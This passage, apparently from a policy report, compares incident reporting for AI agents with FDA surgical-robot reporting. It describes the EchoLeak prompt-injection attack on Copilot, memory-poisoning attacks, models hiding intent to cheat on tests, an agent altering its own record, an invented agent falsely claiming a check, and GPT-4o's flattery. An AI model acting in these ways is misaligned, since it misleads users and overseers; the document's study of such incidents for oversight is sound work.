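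System factors can be difficult to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, had caused the problem in combination. OpenAI had access to its own training records and still offered this only as a hypothesis. A reporting form that requires one definite cause within days would encourage guessing.

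To tell the groups apart, an investigator needs different kinds of evidence. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in the report from what the developer and deployer should keep in case someone investigates:

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Extracts without personal or other sensitive data | All inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, with times and session numbers | All three groups |
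| System documentation | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training methods, design documents, a log of changes and, in severe cases, access to the model itself | System factors |
| Tool records | Each tool's name and version, and what it allows the agent to do | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, how the agent got access, and any errors | Contextual factors |

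The exact version of the agent matters because investigators may want to rerun the task. A manufacturer can test a returned instrument, but a developer that has replaced the model or changed the scaffolding is testing a different product. A rerun also needs the same settings and the same information from the tools, and a website the agent read may have changed since the incident.

Much of the tool information is public or easy to collect, so a useful first report need not be a large burden. The rest of the log is more difficult. It contains the main evidence of a cognitive error, which is the model's reasoning text, outputs and actions, but the reasoning text is among the most sensitive and least reliable records.

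### What nobody outside Microsoft could tell about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot. From public information, they could name a likely factor in each group but could not fully explain any of them.

The system factor was the scaffolding, which did not filter out the malicious instructions or stop the confidential data from leaving. Its design is not public, so outsiders can't know whether a filter failed or Microsoft had never built one for this kind of attack. The contextual factor was an inbox that Copilot could read and anyone could send text to. Little is known about which wordings of the malicious instructions would have worked.

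The cognitive error may have been that Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's request, or that it identified them as coming from someone else and followed them anyway. In the first case, Microsoft would need to mark outside text more clearly, but in the second, clearer marking would do little good because the model would still follow the instructions.

Three records could settle the matter: the log with the email and Copilot's output, the model's reasoning text, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair. They would also show whether the repair removed the cause or only blocked the version of the attack the researchers demonstrated.

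### Memory, delegation and autonomy

Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, concentrate on attacks against agents, so they ask for records that Ezell and colleagues do not emphasise. The most important is probably a history of everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory. An attacker can plant a false statement there weeks before the agent uses it. The log of the final task would then show the agent acting correctly on information it had stored itself. Only the record of the earlier write, with its date and source, would reveal the attack.

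Delegation can similarly hide where an incident began. A user may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to a second agent, which calls an outside tool. Pustozerova and colleagues want the report to trace this chain back to the person or agent that started it. The report should also record whose permissions each agent was using. A payment agent that uses the bookkeeper's login can do everything the bookkeeper can, while one with its own account may have much narrower rights. If money goes missing, this record shows whether the agent got around a restriction or never had one.

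Agents and tools can also cause harm in combination, even when each works as its maker intended. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore ask for the messages between agents, their coordination rules, and a list of the agents that actually took part. Alemzadeh and colleagues similarly argue that looking only for a broken component or a human error in a surgical accident can miss problems in how the parts interact.

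An agent can have more autonomy in use than it was designed to have, so a report should also give both the intended level of human control and what people actually did at each step that mattered. Suppose a developer designs a coding agent so that a person must approve every change, but the user turns on a setting that approves everything automatically. The agent's documentation would describe close human supervision, although nobody was supervising it. Even without that setting, a user who approves 200 changes in an hour is hardly checking them.

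The experts also distinguish between the tools an agent could use and those it did use, and compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they need. Readers of a report can learn what went wrong from a record of each call, including what the agent sent and received, but not from a list of available tools, which shows only what could have gone wrong.

Technical records can be complete and still unhelpful. A log may show that an agent clicked at a certain position on a web page without showing that the button there was labeled "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap. Before the page changes, a person or program has to translate the clicks into actions that an investigator can understand.

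Neither framework has had a thorough test. Ezell and colleagues work through only one incident, EchoLeak, and Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be mandatory. A form with every field could take days to complete, and tired reporters would probably start choosing "unknown", as many do when reporting on devices.

### What companies cannot or will not hand over

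An agent's log can contain customers' emails, bank details and medical information, much of it about people who have nothing to do with the incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest removing such data from the report and giving investigators the full log only if they need it. That works well for many tool errors. But in an attack like EchoLeak, the private email is also the main evidence, and without the email's text, readers of the report could not tell why the agent complied.

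Trade secrets raise a similar problem, since the scaffolding and training methods may be among a developer's most valuable property. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators examine them on the developer's premises or through restricted access to the model. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident at a rival company because the law would then force the rival to disclose confidential information. They give no example of this happening, but the risk is a good reason to decide separately what a company must store and what it must publish.

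Neither question matters if the log no longer exists. Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. The longer period helps with known misuse, but not with an honest mistake that nobody noticed at the time. Ezell and colleagues would keep the short default, extend it once an investigation becomes necessary, and set longer periods for agents that handle financial decisions or use customers' accounts. They would also restrict who can have a zero-retention agreement.

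The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law also doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could comply and still be unable to show how a false account number got into an agent's memory. Storing logs for longer costs money and conflicts with the data protection law principle that companies should keep no more personal data than they need. A reasonable compromise would be to store the full log briefly and the history of memory writes and tool calls for much longer, because that history takes up less space and can leave out most of the private text.

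An agent's own account of an incident can also be misleading. Its reasoning text is sometimes revealing. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a test before they did it. But the text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Research they cite also found that a model penalised for thinking about cheating could learn to hide the intention and cheat anyway. A surgical robot's error log can be wrong too, but nobody has trained the robot in a way that might reward a misleading log.

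Some agents can also change the record, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face hack, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may do the same. Investigators should therefore treat reasoning text as they would a witness statement and check it against outside records, such as a bank's list of payments. They should give even less weight to an explanation the agent gives when questioned afterwards, because it is new text rather than a record of the event.

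### Free text or fixed categories

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text to protect privacy. Reporters would instead choose from fixed categories, each broad enough to contain a fair number of reports. If a published table showed only one payment incident at a pharmaceutical wholesaler in Malta, competitors could easily guess the company. But categories that are too broad group together incidents that need different solutions.

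Categories also make incidents easier to count. A regulator can quickly see how many involved memory, while written narratives might describe the same problem in many different ways. Narratives also create security risks. They can conceal confidential information, and if a regulator uses an AI agent to read the reports, instructions hidden in a quoted email might manipulate that agent too.

The surgical reports are a strong argument for keeping the narrative text. By searching the narratives, researchers found the 160 injuries that reporters had filed under other headings. The robot's error codes and the surgeon's decision in report 2240665 also came from the narrative. Categories cover only what their designers thought of, and even after decades of device reporting, reporters found no suitable code for 15,295 entries. AI agents change much faster than surgical instruments, and few people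 designing a form in 2023 would have included a category for an agent using an abandoned wiki as a message board.

Pustozerova and colleagues' own account of agents supports the same conclusion. If incidents can arise from interactions that never occurred during development or testing, a list drawn up in advance will miss some of the most important ones. They also mention a less drastic option, varying the level of detail according to whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court.

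That option seems better than giving up narratives. The regulator would receive a short text and a set of categories, and reporters could select several causes. The public would get the categories and an edited text. This is feasible because the FDA already edits device reports before publication, although editing takes staff time and agents' logs contain more private material than most device reports. The regulator should also regularly read the entries marked "no suitable category" and add categories for problems that keep coming up.

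### The same incident, reported twice

The following incident is invented. The wholesaler's agent has paid a supplier's invoice into a fraudster's account, and the developer has to report it. A vague report might read:

> The agent made an incorrect payment on behalf of a business customer. The customer contacted support. The developer reviewed the case and found no malfunction in the model. Incorrect supplier information may have contributed. The developer has reminded the customer to check payment details and continues to improve its safeguards.

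Nothing in this is necessarily false. But a regulator could not tell whether the fault lay with the agent, the wholesaler or the supplier, or whether it could happen again tomorrow at another company. A better report would take up less than a page:

> On February 2, 2027, the agent read an email sent in the name of a packaging supplier that gave a new bank account, and saved the account number in its memory. On March 9 it passed an invoice from that supplier to a second agent, which paid €14,200 into the new account. The real supplier asked for its money on April 6, and the wholesaler told the developer the same day. The bank has not recovered the payment. An employee was supposed to approve every change of bank details, but the approval step covered only the supplier database, not the agent's memory, so nobody saw the change. The agent wrote in its reasoning text of March 9 that it had checked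 the account against the database, but the tool records show no such check.

The fields that go with it would be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, the scaffolding and the payment tool |
| Designed autonomy | Human approval for new bank details; automatic payment below €20,000 |
| Actual autonomy | No human approval at any step |
| Permissions | Both agents used the bookkeeper's bank login |
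| Contextual factor | Fraudulent email in an inbox the agent could read |
| System factor | Approval step did not cover the agent's memory |
| Cognitive errors | Accepted the email as genuine; did not check the database before payment |
| Evidence kept | Email, history of memory writes, full log of March 9, bank record |
| Evidence lost | Full log of February 2, which the developer deleted after 30 days |
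| Still unknown | Why the agent trusted the email; whether other customers' agents have stored the same account number |

The developer saved the log of March 9 two days before it would have been deleted. If the supplier had complained a week later, the false statement about the database check would have been lost too. In the public version, the regulator could replace the exact dates and the amount with ranges, leave out the supplier's trade, and still explain how the payment got past the approval step.

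## How patterns of malfunction are found or missed

A clear report can explain why an AI agent misdirected one payment, but to find out whether the same thing is happening at other companies, somebody has to read many reports together and notice what they have in common. Intuitive and the FDA have caught some hazards of surgical robots this way. They are still arguing with critics about other hazards, partly because the relevant reports are hard to find and group.

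### Sorting ten thousand narratives

The language-processing program of Alemzadeh and colleagues had to interpret narratives like this invented one: "A piece of the grasper fell into the abdomen. The surgeon retrieved it. No injury." The program could recognise "grasper" because the researchers had taken the terms for instruments and operations from Intuitive's catalogue and website. Software that labels parts of speech helped connect "piece" with "fell", and the negation rules dealt with "no injury". But the keyword search would have missed the report, however clear its narrative, if the reporter had left the device and manufacturer names blank.

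The program removed records with the same database key, which occur when one report lists several devices. This misses some duplicates because the database keeps a separate record for each source, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, a page for people who download the reports. An event reported by a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a voluntary reporter appears four times. Such duplicates probably had little effect on the robot study, because so few of its reports came from anyone but the manufacturer.

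Alemzadeh and colleagues checked reports by hand, which could reveal a report in the wrong category but not one the keyword search had missed. They give no accuracy figure for the program, so it is hard to say how many reports it misread or missed.

The sorting brought out which malfunctions were common and which ones disrupted operations:

| Malfunction | Share of all reports | Restarts | Switches to another technique | Postponed operations |
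|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 14.7% | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Arcing (sparking) instruments or damaged tip covers | 10.5% | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 10.1% | 31 | 93 | 21 |
| System errors | 5.0% | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Video and imaging problems | 2.6% | 53 | 145 | 94 |
| Other | 47.9% | 20 | 62 | 13 |

The study's abstract gives 8.6 percent for unintended operation instead of 10.1 percent. This may be a copying error, since 8.6 percent is also the share of those events in which the team switched to another technique. The count of 1,078 reports supports the 10.1 percent figure.

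System errors appear in only one report in twenty, but they were involved in 69 percent of all restarts, 42 percent of switches to another technique and 49 percent of postponements. Together with video problems, they account for most of each. A simple count of reports would have made them look like a minor problem. An engineer who wanted fewer interrupted operations would start with system errors, though the sparking instruments might come first if the goal were fewer injuries.

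The researchers also tracked each type of malfunction over time. The overall malfunction rate per procedure fell after 2006, but the rates for arcing and broken instruments stayed roughly constant, so whatever made the robots more reliable seems to have had little effect on the instruments. Reports of broken instruments then jumped in 2012, when Intuitive changed its reporting practice.

### Comparing shares of reports

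Counting reports by category does not show whether a problem is unusual, since every electrical machine sometimes loses power. To find out, analysts can use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one product's reports that mention a problem with the share among reports on other products. The method does not require figures on how often people use the products, so it is useful where those figures are missing.

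Suppose that 30 of 600 reports on one robot mention power loss, against 100 of 10,000 reports on other devices:

(30 / 600) ÷ (100 / 10,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

Power loss is five times as common among the robot's reports, so somebody should look into it. Now the robot's maker decides to report every scratched cable and files 600 more reports, none of them about power:

(30 / 1,200) ÷ (100 / 10,000) = 2.5% ÷ 1% = 2.5

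The ratio has halved, although the robot is as dangerous as before. Intuitive's additional reports on cable breaks would have lowered the ratio for every other da Vinci fault in the same way.

The result also depends on which devices the robot is compared with. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, the problem code reporters used most between late April and late August 2026 was for implants that had failed to fuse with bone, with 172,790 entries. A plain metal implant cannot lose power, so almost any electrical machine would seem to have an alarming share of power failures when compared with these reports. Comparing the robot with other powered equipment in the operating room would be fairer.

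Reports of the same problem can also be split across several codes. A reporter whose robot went dark could reasonably choose "Circuit Failure", "No Display/Image", "Computer Operating System Problem" or a general code for electrical problems, and reporters used each of these codes thousands of times in those four months. If only 10 of the 30 reports in the example carried the code an analyst searched for, and nothing else changed, the first ratio would be 1.7 instead of 5.

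### Power loss in the da Vinci 5

The dispute over the da Vinci 5 began with a letter that Intuitive sent to its US customers in December 2024. According to *Citizen Petition*, the February 2026 request for a recall, Intuitive acknowledged in the letter that power fluctuations could repeatedly interrupt the robot and damage its circuit boards. Intuitive advised hospitals to unplug parts of the system daily, reset circuit breakers, or install an external backup power supply.

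The petitioners, three officers of the patient-safety organisation HARMS, argue that Intuitive has left hospitals to work around a weakness in the robot's design. They trace the possible loss of working space to the pump that keeps the patient's abdomen inflated, which shares its power supply with the rest of the tower. They asked for the most serious class of recall, which is for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

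To find out how common the problem was, the petitioners searched MAUDE reports through a proprietary platform and narrowed the results in stages:

| Filter | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Da Vinci or robotic-assisted device, power or shutdown problem, and further keywords such as "aborted" | 2,435 |
| Received after January 1, 2025 | 928 |
| Filed under the da Vinci 5's clearance number | 50 |
| Relevant when the petitioners read them | 17 to 35 |

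The clearance number identifies the application under which the FDA allowed a device on the market. Filtering by it removed 878 reports. Most of these probably concerned older da Vinci models, which are far more common, but the petitioners complain that some reports have the wrong number or none. Their one example, a report on the older da Vinci Xi, shows that numbers are sometimes missing but not that the filter removed any da Vinci 5 reports. They could have checked by searching the 878 reports for the brand name and model number, which the FDA lists as separate fields.

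Reading the last 50 reports did not establish the number either, because the narratives often don't make the cause clear. Of the 15 reports excerpted in the petition, eight mention a power cut or loss of power. In one of the other seven, the surgeon was working near large pulsating vessels in the chest when the robot announced that it was about to shut down. The screens went black and the arms froze until it had restarted. In another, an instrument kept delivering energy for two or three seconds after the system had shut down and the surgeon had taken their foot off the pedal. Both events were dangerous, but they may have been unrelated to the hospital's power supply.

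Intuitive had already defended itself before the petition. Its *Clarification Regarding December 2024 Customer Communication* (2026), published in January, attributes the interruptions to wall outlets at a limited number of hospitals. The company says its letter only repeated advice from the robot's instructions and identified no new hazard or malfunction. It has since updated the software, which it calls a preventive step, and reports no related complaints in more than 36,000 procedures since the latest update.

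Both sides may be partly right. Intuitive is not responsible for a hospital power cut, but the robot's design determines how well it recovers from one. In two of the cases that began with a hospital power problem, the system would not start properly afterwards, and Intuitive attributed this to a failed computer board in the tower.

The 36,000 procedures without a related complaint are encouraging, though the number is fairly small. According to the petition, Intuitive placed 362 of these robots in 2024 and 870 in 2025. If hospitals used them about as often as other da Vinci robots, they performed very roughly 220,000 procedures with them in 2025. At the rate implied by the 17 to 35 reports, 36,000 procedures would produce about three to six complaints. The absence of any suggests that the update helped. But if only three were expected, there could be none by chance, and the company decides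 which complaints count as related.

It is unclear how the FDA answered the petition. The FDA's device news page lists no alerts from early August to late November 2026 about power loss in the da Vinci 5. This is weak evidence, because the list has gaps and might not include a reply to a petition.

### Five reports that led to a recall

Far fewer reports led to a recall of stapler cartridges in March 2026. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, Intuitive asked hospitals to return the gray 8 mm cartridges for its SureForm 30 stapler after a patient died during an operation. It had received the report of the death in December and four other reports of bleeding between January 2024 and January 2026. The da Vinci had indicated that the stapler had completed its cycle, but the staple line was incomplete. Intuitive was still looking for the root cause when it recalled the cartridges.

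Five reports in two years would be hard to notice in a statistical comparison of all da Vinci reports. They stood out because they linked the same failure of one small part to the same kind of harm, and because one patient had died. Acting on incomplete evidence also caused little disruption, since surgeons could use other cartridges. Recalling more than a thousand da Vinci 5 robots would disrupt many operations, and it is less clear what Intuitive would have to repair.

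Reports of another da Vinci 5 fault were also easy to group. In February 2025 Intuitive issued a correction for every da Vinci 5 console built before December 20, 2024, because the foot pedals could stay pressed if a spring failed. The FDA's recall record lists an increase in complaints as the reason for the correction and the device's design as the cause of the fault. Surgeons notice a stuck pedal at once, and most would probably describe it in similar words.

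Some hazards may never produce a recognisable pattern of complaints. According to another FDA recall record, Intuitive told customers in November 2025 to stop using certain equipment because a software error had left robotic arms in clinical use even though they had failed a diagnostic test. The test was meant to find bent screws in the mechanism that moves an instrument in and out, before they could break. A surgeon would probably have noticed nothing until a screw broke, so only the company's own data could give an early warning.

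### One report for 1,400 injuries

Analysts cannot find a pattern in reports that are missing from the database. From 1997 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic spreadsheets instead of individual reports on well-known problems, under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme. The FDA has since published files containing more than six million of these records, but they are still separate from MAUDE.

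*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 KFF Health News investigation, found that the programme began for a good reason. About 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and a spreadsheet made it easier to spot a new problem or a sudden increase. With few exceptions, manufacturers still had to report deaths individually. But the FDA stopped publishing the list of exempt devices, and even a former FDA commissioner told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

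Surgeons who relied on MAUDE got a false picture of how often ordinary surgical staplers malfunctioned. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, manufacturers filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in the hidden files.

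Ending an exemption can also create a false pattern. Medtronic, a large maker of staplers, filed 1,000 public reports on its staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended. Someone who knew only the public figures might have thought the staples had become much more dangerous.

Surgical robots had a different exemption, for injuries alleged in lawsuits. KFF Health News reported that within months of the Johns Hopkins team's criticism in 2013, the FDA let Intuitive file a single public report on about 1,400 alleged injuries, some dating back to 2004. Intuitive sent the details directly to the agency in a spreadsheet. It later filed similar reports on 99 and 130 injuries.

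The exemption is a serious problem for the 14-year study of robot reports, which found 1,391 injuries. Alemzadeh told KFF Health News that she had not known about it. The study would have counted the filing as one event if it arrived before the end of 2013, and left it out if it arrived later. Either way, the true number of alleged injuries could be up to twice the study's count, though the gap is probably smaller because some of these patients may also have had individual reports. Still, the exemption is a reason to doubt that the rate of harm stayed level after 2007.

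The FDA revoked the summary reporting exemptions in June 2019 but continued to accept summaries. More than 5,600 types of device were already eligible for a newer programme that lets manufacturers summarise malfunctions in public reports. The agency also kept granting exemptions it never made public, according to a BMJ study described in Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026). The study found that 57 percent of the summary reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11 percent wrongly stated they covered only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. It is unclear whether any of these involved surgical robots.

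MAUDE has a field for the number of events that a report summarises. Researchers should therefore add up the numbers in that field instead of counting reports, although the BMJ study shows that even this total would be too low.

### What AEMS changes

The FDA's new database, AEMS, should at least make reports easier to search. A MAUDE search returns at most 500 records, and users can search only a fraction of the fields they can see (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*, 2026). AEMS already offers charts and sorting for drug reports. According to Morgan Lewis, its device reports will go back to 1986 if it treats devices the same way. The FDA plans to publish reports in real time and expects to save about $120 million over five years by replacing seven databases.

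It is unclear whether device reports have moved from MAUDE to AEMS. Chen (2026), a trade guide from June, states that the FDA has already migrated MAUDE's historical data. But in July the FDA's download page still described the move as upcoming, and analysts were using MAUDE in August. Between August and late November, the FDA's device news page announced no switch. Both systems may be running at the same time.

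A better search page will not improve the reports. The FDA gives much the same warnings about AEMS as about MAUDE. If a da Vinci 5 report lacks the clearance number, a search by that number will miss it in AEMS, as it did in MAUDE.

The move could even interrupt some patterns in the data. In May 2026 the FDA announced it would stop supporting certain adverse event codes in device reports. Unless analysts link the old codes to their replacements, a problem may seem to disappear when reporters can no longer select its code. Easier charts could also mislead more people, because a sharp rise looks convincing whatever its cause.

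### Reading reports with language models

A language model could do much of the work that the da Vinci 5 petitioners did by hand. It could match "the screens went black" with "the tower would not boot" as possible descriptions of the same problem, without a dictionary listing every such phrase. It could also separate failures that followed a hospital power cut from those that didn't, and mark the narratives that are too vague to classify. This would be clearly better than searching for keywords such as "shutdown".

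Anyone relying on such a model would first have to measure its accuracy on a sample of reports that people have read. In its description of AEMS, the FDA mentions AI tools that redact and digitise reports but gives no error rates for them.

Even a very accurate model can produce a misleading count if the problem is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reports concern power loss. The model finds 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, or 99 reports. It works well as a first filter, because a person can read the 194 flagged reports instead of all 10,000 and miss only five cases. But if the regulator published the model's count without that check, power loss would appear almost twice as common as it is.

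The regulator would also have to reclassify old reports whenever it adopted a new model. Otherwise, malfunctions could appear to have increased just because the new model detected more of them in the reports.

### Connecting reports on AI agents

Patterns could be even easier to miss with AI agents, because many products can use the same model. A wholesaler's payment agent, a travel company's booking agent and a law firm's research agent may have different brand names and different sellers, although one developer's model runs all three. In this invented example, some reports describe agents that falsely stated they had checked something:

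| Product | Model | All reports | Reports of a false statement about a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | A | 40 | 3 |
| Booking agent | A | 50 | 4 |
| Research agent | A | 60 | 5 |
| All other products | Other models | 1,000 | 10 |

Each seller could easily dismiss its three, four or five reports as isolated errors. Across the sellers, 12 of 150 reports on products with model A (8 percent) describe the problem, compared with 1 percent of reports on products with other models, which gives a proportional reporting ratio of 8.

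An analyst can make this comparison only if each report names the underlying model. A deployer may not know which model it is using, so the software should enter the model and its exact version automatically. A product-level identifier like the da Vinci 5's clearance number would not be enough, because it can't show whether a robot had the latest software update when it failed, and AI developers may change their agents much more often than Intuitive changes its robots.

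The fault may also lie outside the model. If the three agents all used the same program to read documents, that program might have shown a check as successful when it was not. Analysts who grouped reports only by model would then suspect the wrong company. Reports should identify the main tools in the same standardised way, so that analysts can also group reports by tool.

Shared categories matter as much as shared identifiers. If one company files the false statements under "hallucination", another under "deception" and a third under "user error", a search for any one of these terms will miss some of the 12 reports. The regulator should define each category with examples and publish a conversion table whenever it changes the list. It should also calculate ratios separately for serious incidents, so that diligent reporting of minor ones does not make a developer's serious problems look smaller.

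The FDA's experience is also a warning about any rule that lets AI developers summarise minor incidents. Every incident in a summary should have its own line with a date, category and model version, and the regulator's software should check that the stated total matches the number of lines. The regulator should publish any exemption it grants.

One body has to receive all these reports and read them together. California, New York and Illinois are likely to receive reports on the same incidents, because their laws cover the same developers and share a definition. They will need a common incident number to avoid counting one event three times. Under the EU's Article 73, reports will generally go to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. France might learn about the payment agent, Poland about the booking agent and Spain about the research agent, and no authority would see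 enough to suspect the model. A shared European file would solve this, provided national authorities submit complete reports and not just totals.

Such a body could also follow up a suspicion faster than the FDA can with surgical instruments, because hospitals throw many of them away. It could ask the developer of model A to search its stored activity logs for the same false statement in other customers' runs. The developer might find that the 12 reported cases were the only ones, or that there were thousands more that nobody had noticed.

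## Deadlines, penalties and protection for those who report

Five reports on stapler cartridges were enough for a recall, but reports are only useful as warnings if companies file them soon after learning of an event. US law sets deadlines for this, backed by the threat of penalties. Most manufacturers' reports arrive on time, but hundreds of thousands do not, and the FDA objected to the same violation at Intuitive three times in just over ten years. Aviation regulators rely more on protecting the people who report. That approach may suit engineers who work on AI agents better than the companies that sell the agents.

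### How long companies and hospitals have

The deadlines for device reports depend on who is reporting and how urgent the event is, as the FDA sets out:

| Reporter | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | 10 work days | FDA and manufacturer |
| Hospital | Serious injury | 10 work days | Manufacturer |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | 30 calendar days | FDA |
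| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action against an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | 5 work days | FDA |

These periods can run one after the other. If a robot seriously injures a patient, the hospital has about two weeks to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. Even if both report on time, the FDA may learn of the injury about six weeks after the surgical team does.

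Other countries allow less time. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, says EU device manufacturers have two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. China requires notice of a death within 24 hours, Canada within ten days and Japan generally within 15. Although a longer deadline gives the manufacturer time to retrieve and examine the instrument, the first report need not wait for the investigation, because US manufacturers must already file a supplementary report when new facts emerge.

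The deadline also depends on when the clock starts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer becomes aware of an event as soon as any employee, even a repair technician, has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The five-day clock usually starts later, when a manager or someone who handles reports realises that the company has to act. Trend analysis can prompt that realisation, so a company that never analyses trends may never start the five-day clock.

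### Six hundred thousand late reports

Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues measured how well manufacturers meet the 30-day limit. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, they examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date the company said it had learned of each event with the date the report arrived.

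| Type of report | Reports | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the published counts. Two thirds of the late reports, or 9.1 percent of all reports, arrived more than 180 days after the company learned of the event.

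These shares are minimums, because another 685,094 reports had missing or invalid dates. Some dates implied that the FDA received the report before the company knew of the event. Overall, 71 percent of reports were on time, and nearly 30 percent were either late or impossible to check. Among the reports with valid dates, 16 percent were late. BMJ Group opens its summary by saying that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that is true only if every report without a valid date was late.

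Even a valid date depends on the company having entered it accurately. A manufacturer could make a late report look on time by giving a later date for when it learned of the event, and Everhart and colleagues list misreported dates among their study's limits.

A few of the 3,028 manufacturers studied account for most late reports. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, attributes 25.2 percent of late reports to Becton Dickinson, 19.5 percent to Medtronic and 10.1 percent to the dental company Dentsply. Intuitive isn't among the five companies that MedTech Dive names as having the most late reports. Most companies file most of their reports on time, so the deadline seems realistic.

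Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent were late for devices in the FDA's highest risk class, compared with 6.9 percent for those in the lowest. One possible reason is that events with complex devices take longer to verify. Everhart and colleagues could not establish why companies reported late, and they consider both honest checking and deliberate withholding possible.

BD's explanation shows how hard these are to separate. The company told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from service records, not customer complaints. It said that after an inspection in March 2020 it had reviewed 2 million of these records, from 2018 onwards, and found events it should have reported. That may well be true, and if so, BD was conscientious once it started looking. But if its technicians had written down information that reasonably suggested a reportable event, then under the regulation the company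 had been aware of it all along.

Late reports also tend to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7 percent of the total. According to Schneider, on-time reports on this device came in steadily, and then all the late ones arrived in the month the company recalled it. A researcher watching the database would have seen nothing unusual until the company had already acted. Similarly, Philips had accumulated thousands of reports on crumbling foam in its breathing machines before it notified the FDA, according to an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica that MedTech Dive cites. Philips recalled more than 15 million machines in 2021.

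### Delays that the FDA allows

Since 2018, the FDA has allowed eligible manufacturers to summarise certain malfunctions in quarterly reports, so it may not learn of a malfunction in early January until spring.

The BMJ study of summary reports, which Kenner covered on November 20, 2026, found that companies had come to rely more on summaries and that the information in them was often late and incomplete. In 38 percent of the reports, the company had chosen "insufficient information" as the device problem.

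The FDA shares responsibility for this. It said it was ending the older summary programme "in the spirit of public transparency", but a company with one of its unpublished exemptions broke no rule by summarising events. Entering the wrong number of events did break the rules, and that error hid nearly 12,000 events, but the FDA accepted those reports too. Its software could have caught many of them with a simple check, such as rejecting any summary that listed only one event.

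### The FDA's warning to Intuitive

The FDA's main enforcement action against Intuitive concerned a related duty, which is to report field corrections. A field correction is a change made to a device or its instructions to reduce a health risk, and it may be only a letter to customers. The manufacturer must normally tell the agency about it within ten working days.

FDA inspectors visited Intuitive in California between April 1 and May 30, 2013. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), dated July 16, lists four corrections that the company had not reported:

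| Date | What Intuitive told hospitals |
|---|---|
| October 2011 | How to use the tip covers on electrical instruments, and which generators to use with them |
| October 2011 | That the FDA had not cleared the da Vinci for thyroid removal |
| October 2011 | How to inspect the tubes that guide the instruments, flush the instruments and move the robot between buildings |
| January 2013 | New limits on surgery through the mouth, including a warning against using it on children |

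The most serious matter was the tip covers, which insulate the instrument. Current escaping through damaged covers had burnt patients. BioSpace's *FDA*, a news item on the inspection, counts 134 complaints and 83 medical device reports about the covers in 2010 and 2011. The FDA therefore had dozens of reports on the hazard, but it did not learn that Intuitive had written to hospitals about it until the inspection, on April 19, 2013, 18 months after the letters were sent. The injury reports alone did not allow the FDA to judge whether the company's response was adequate.

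Intuitive had been warned before. Inspectors had recorded violations of the same rule in December 2002, and the FDA had written to the company about it in February 2008. In 2013 the agency rejected Intuitive's first response, partly because two internal procedures seemed to contradict each other. Under one, staff would review every correction with an FDA coordinator or an outside expert, while under the other, the least serious corrections went to the company's own head of regulatory affairs.

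The inspectors also raised a design problem. Surgeons commonly clean electrical instruments inside the patient during an operation, and Intuitive knew of injuries from this because it had filed 82 reports on them in two years. The company had printed a warning against the practice but could not show that it had considered it when designing the instruments.

In the letter, the FDA threatened product seizure, a court injunction and fines, but none of these seems to have followed. *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical's Warning on Field Corrections* (Hollis) reports that the FDA closed the case on April 25, 2014, after deciding that the company had addressed the violations.

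Investors reacted more strongly. ODT's *Intuitive Surgical Shares Fall* (2013) reported that Intuitive disclosed the letter on July 18, 2013 and cut its forecast of sales growth to between zero and 7 percent the same day. We cannot tell how much of the fall in the share price was due to the letter rather than the forecast.

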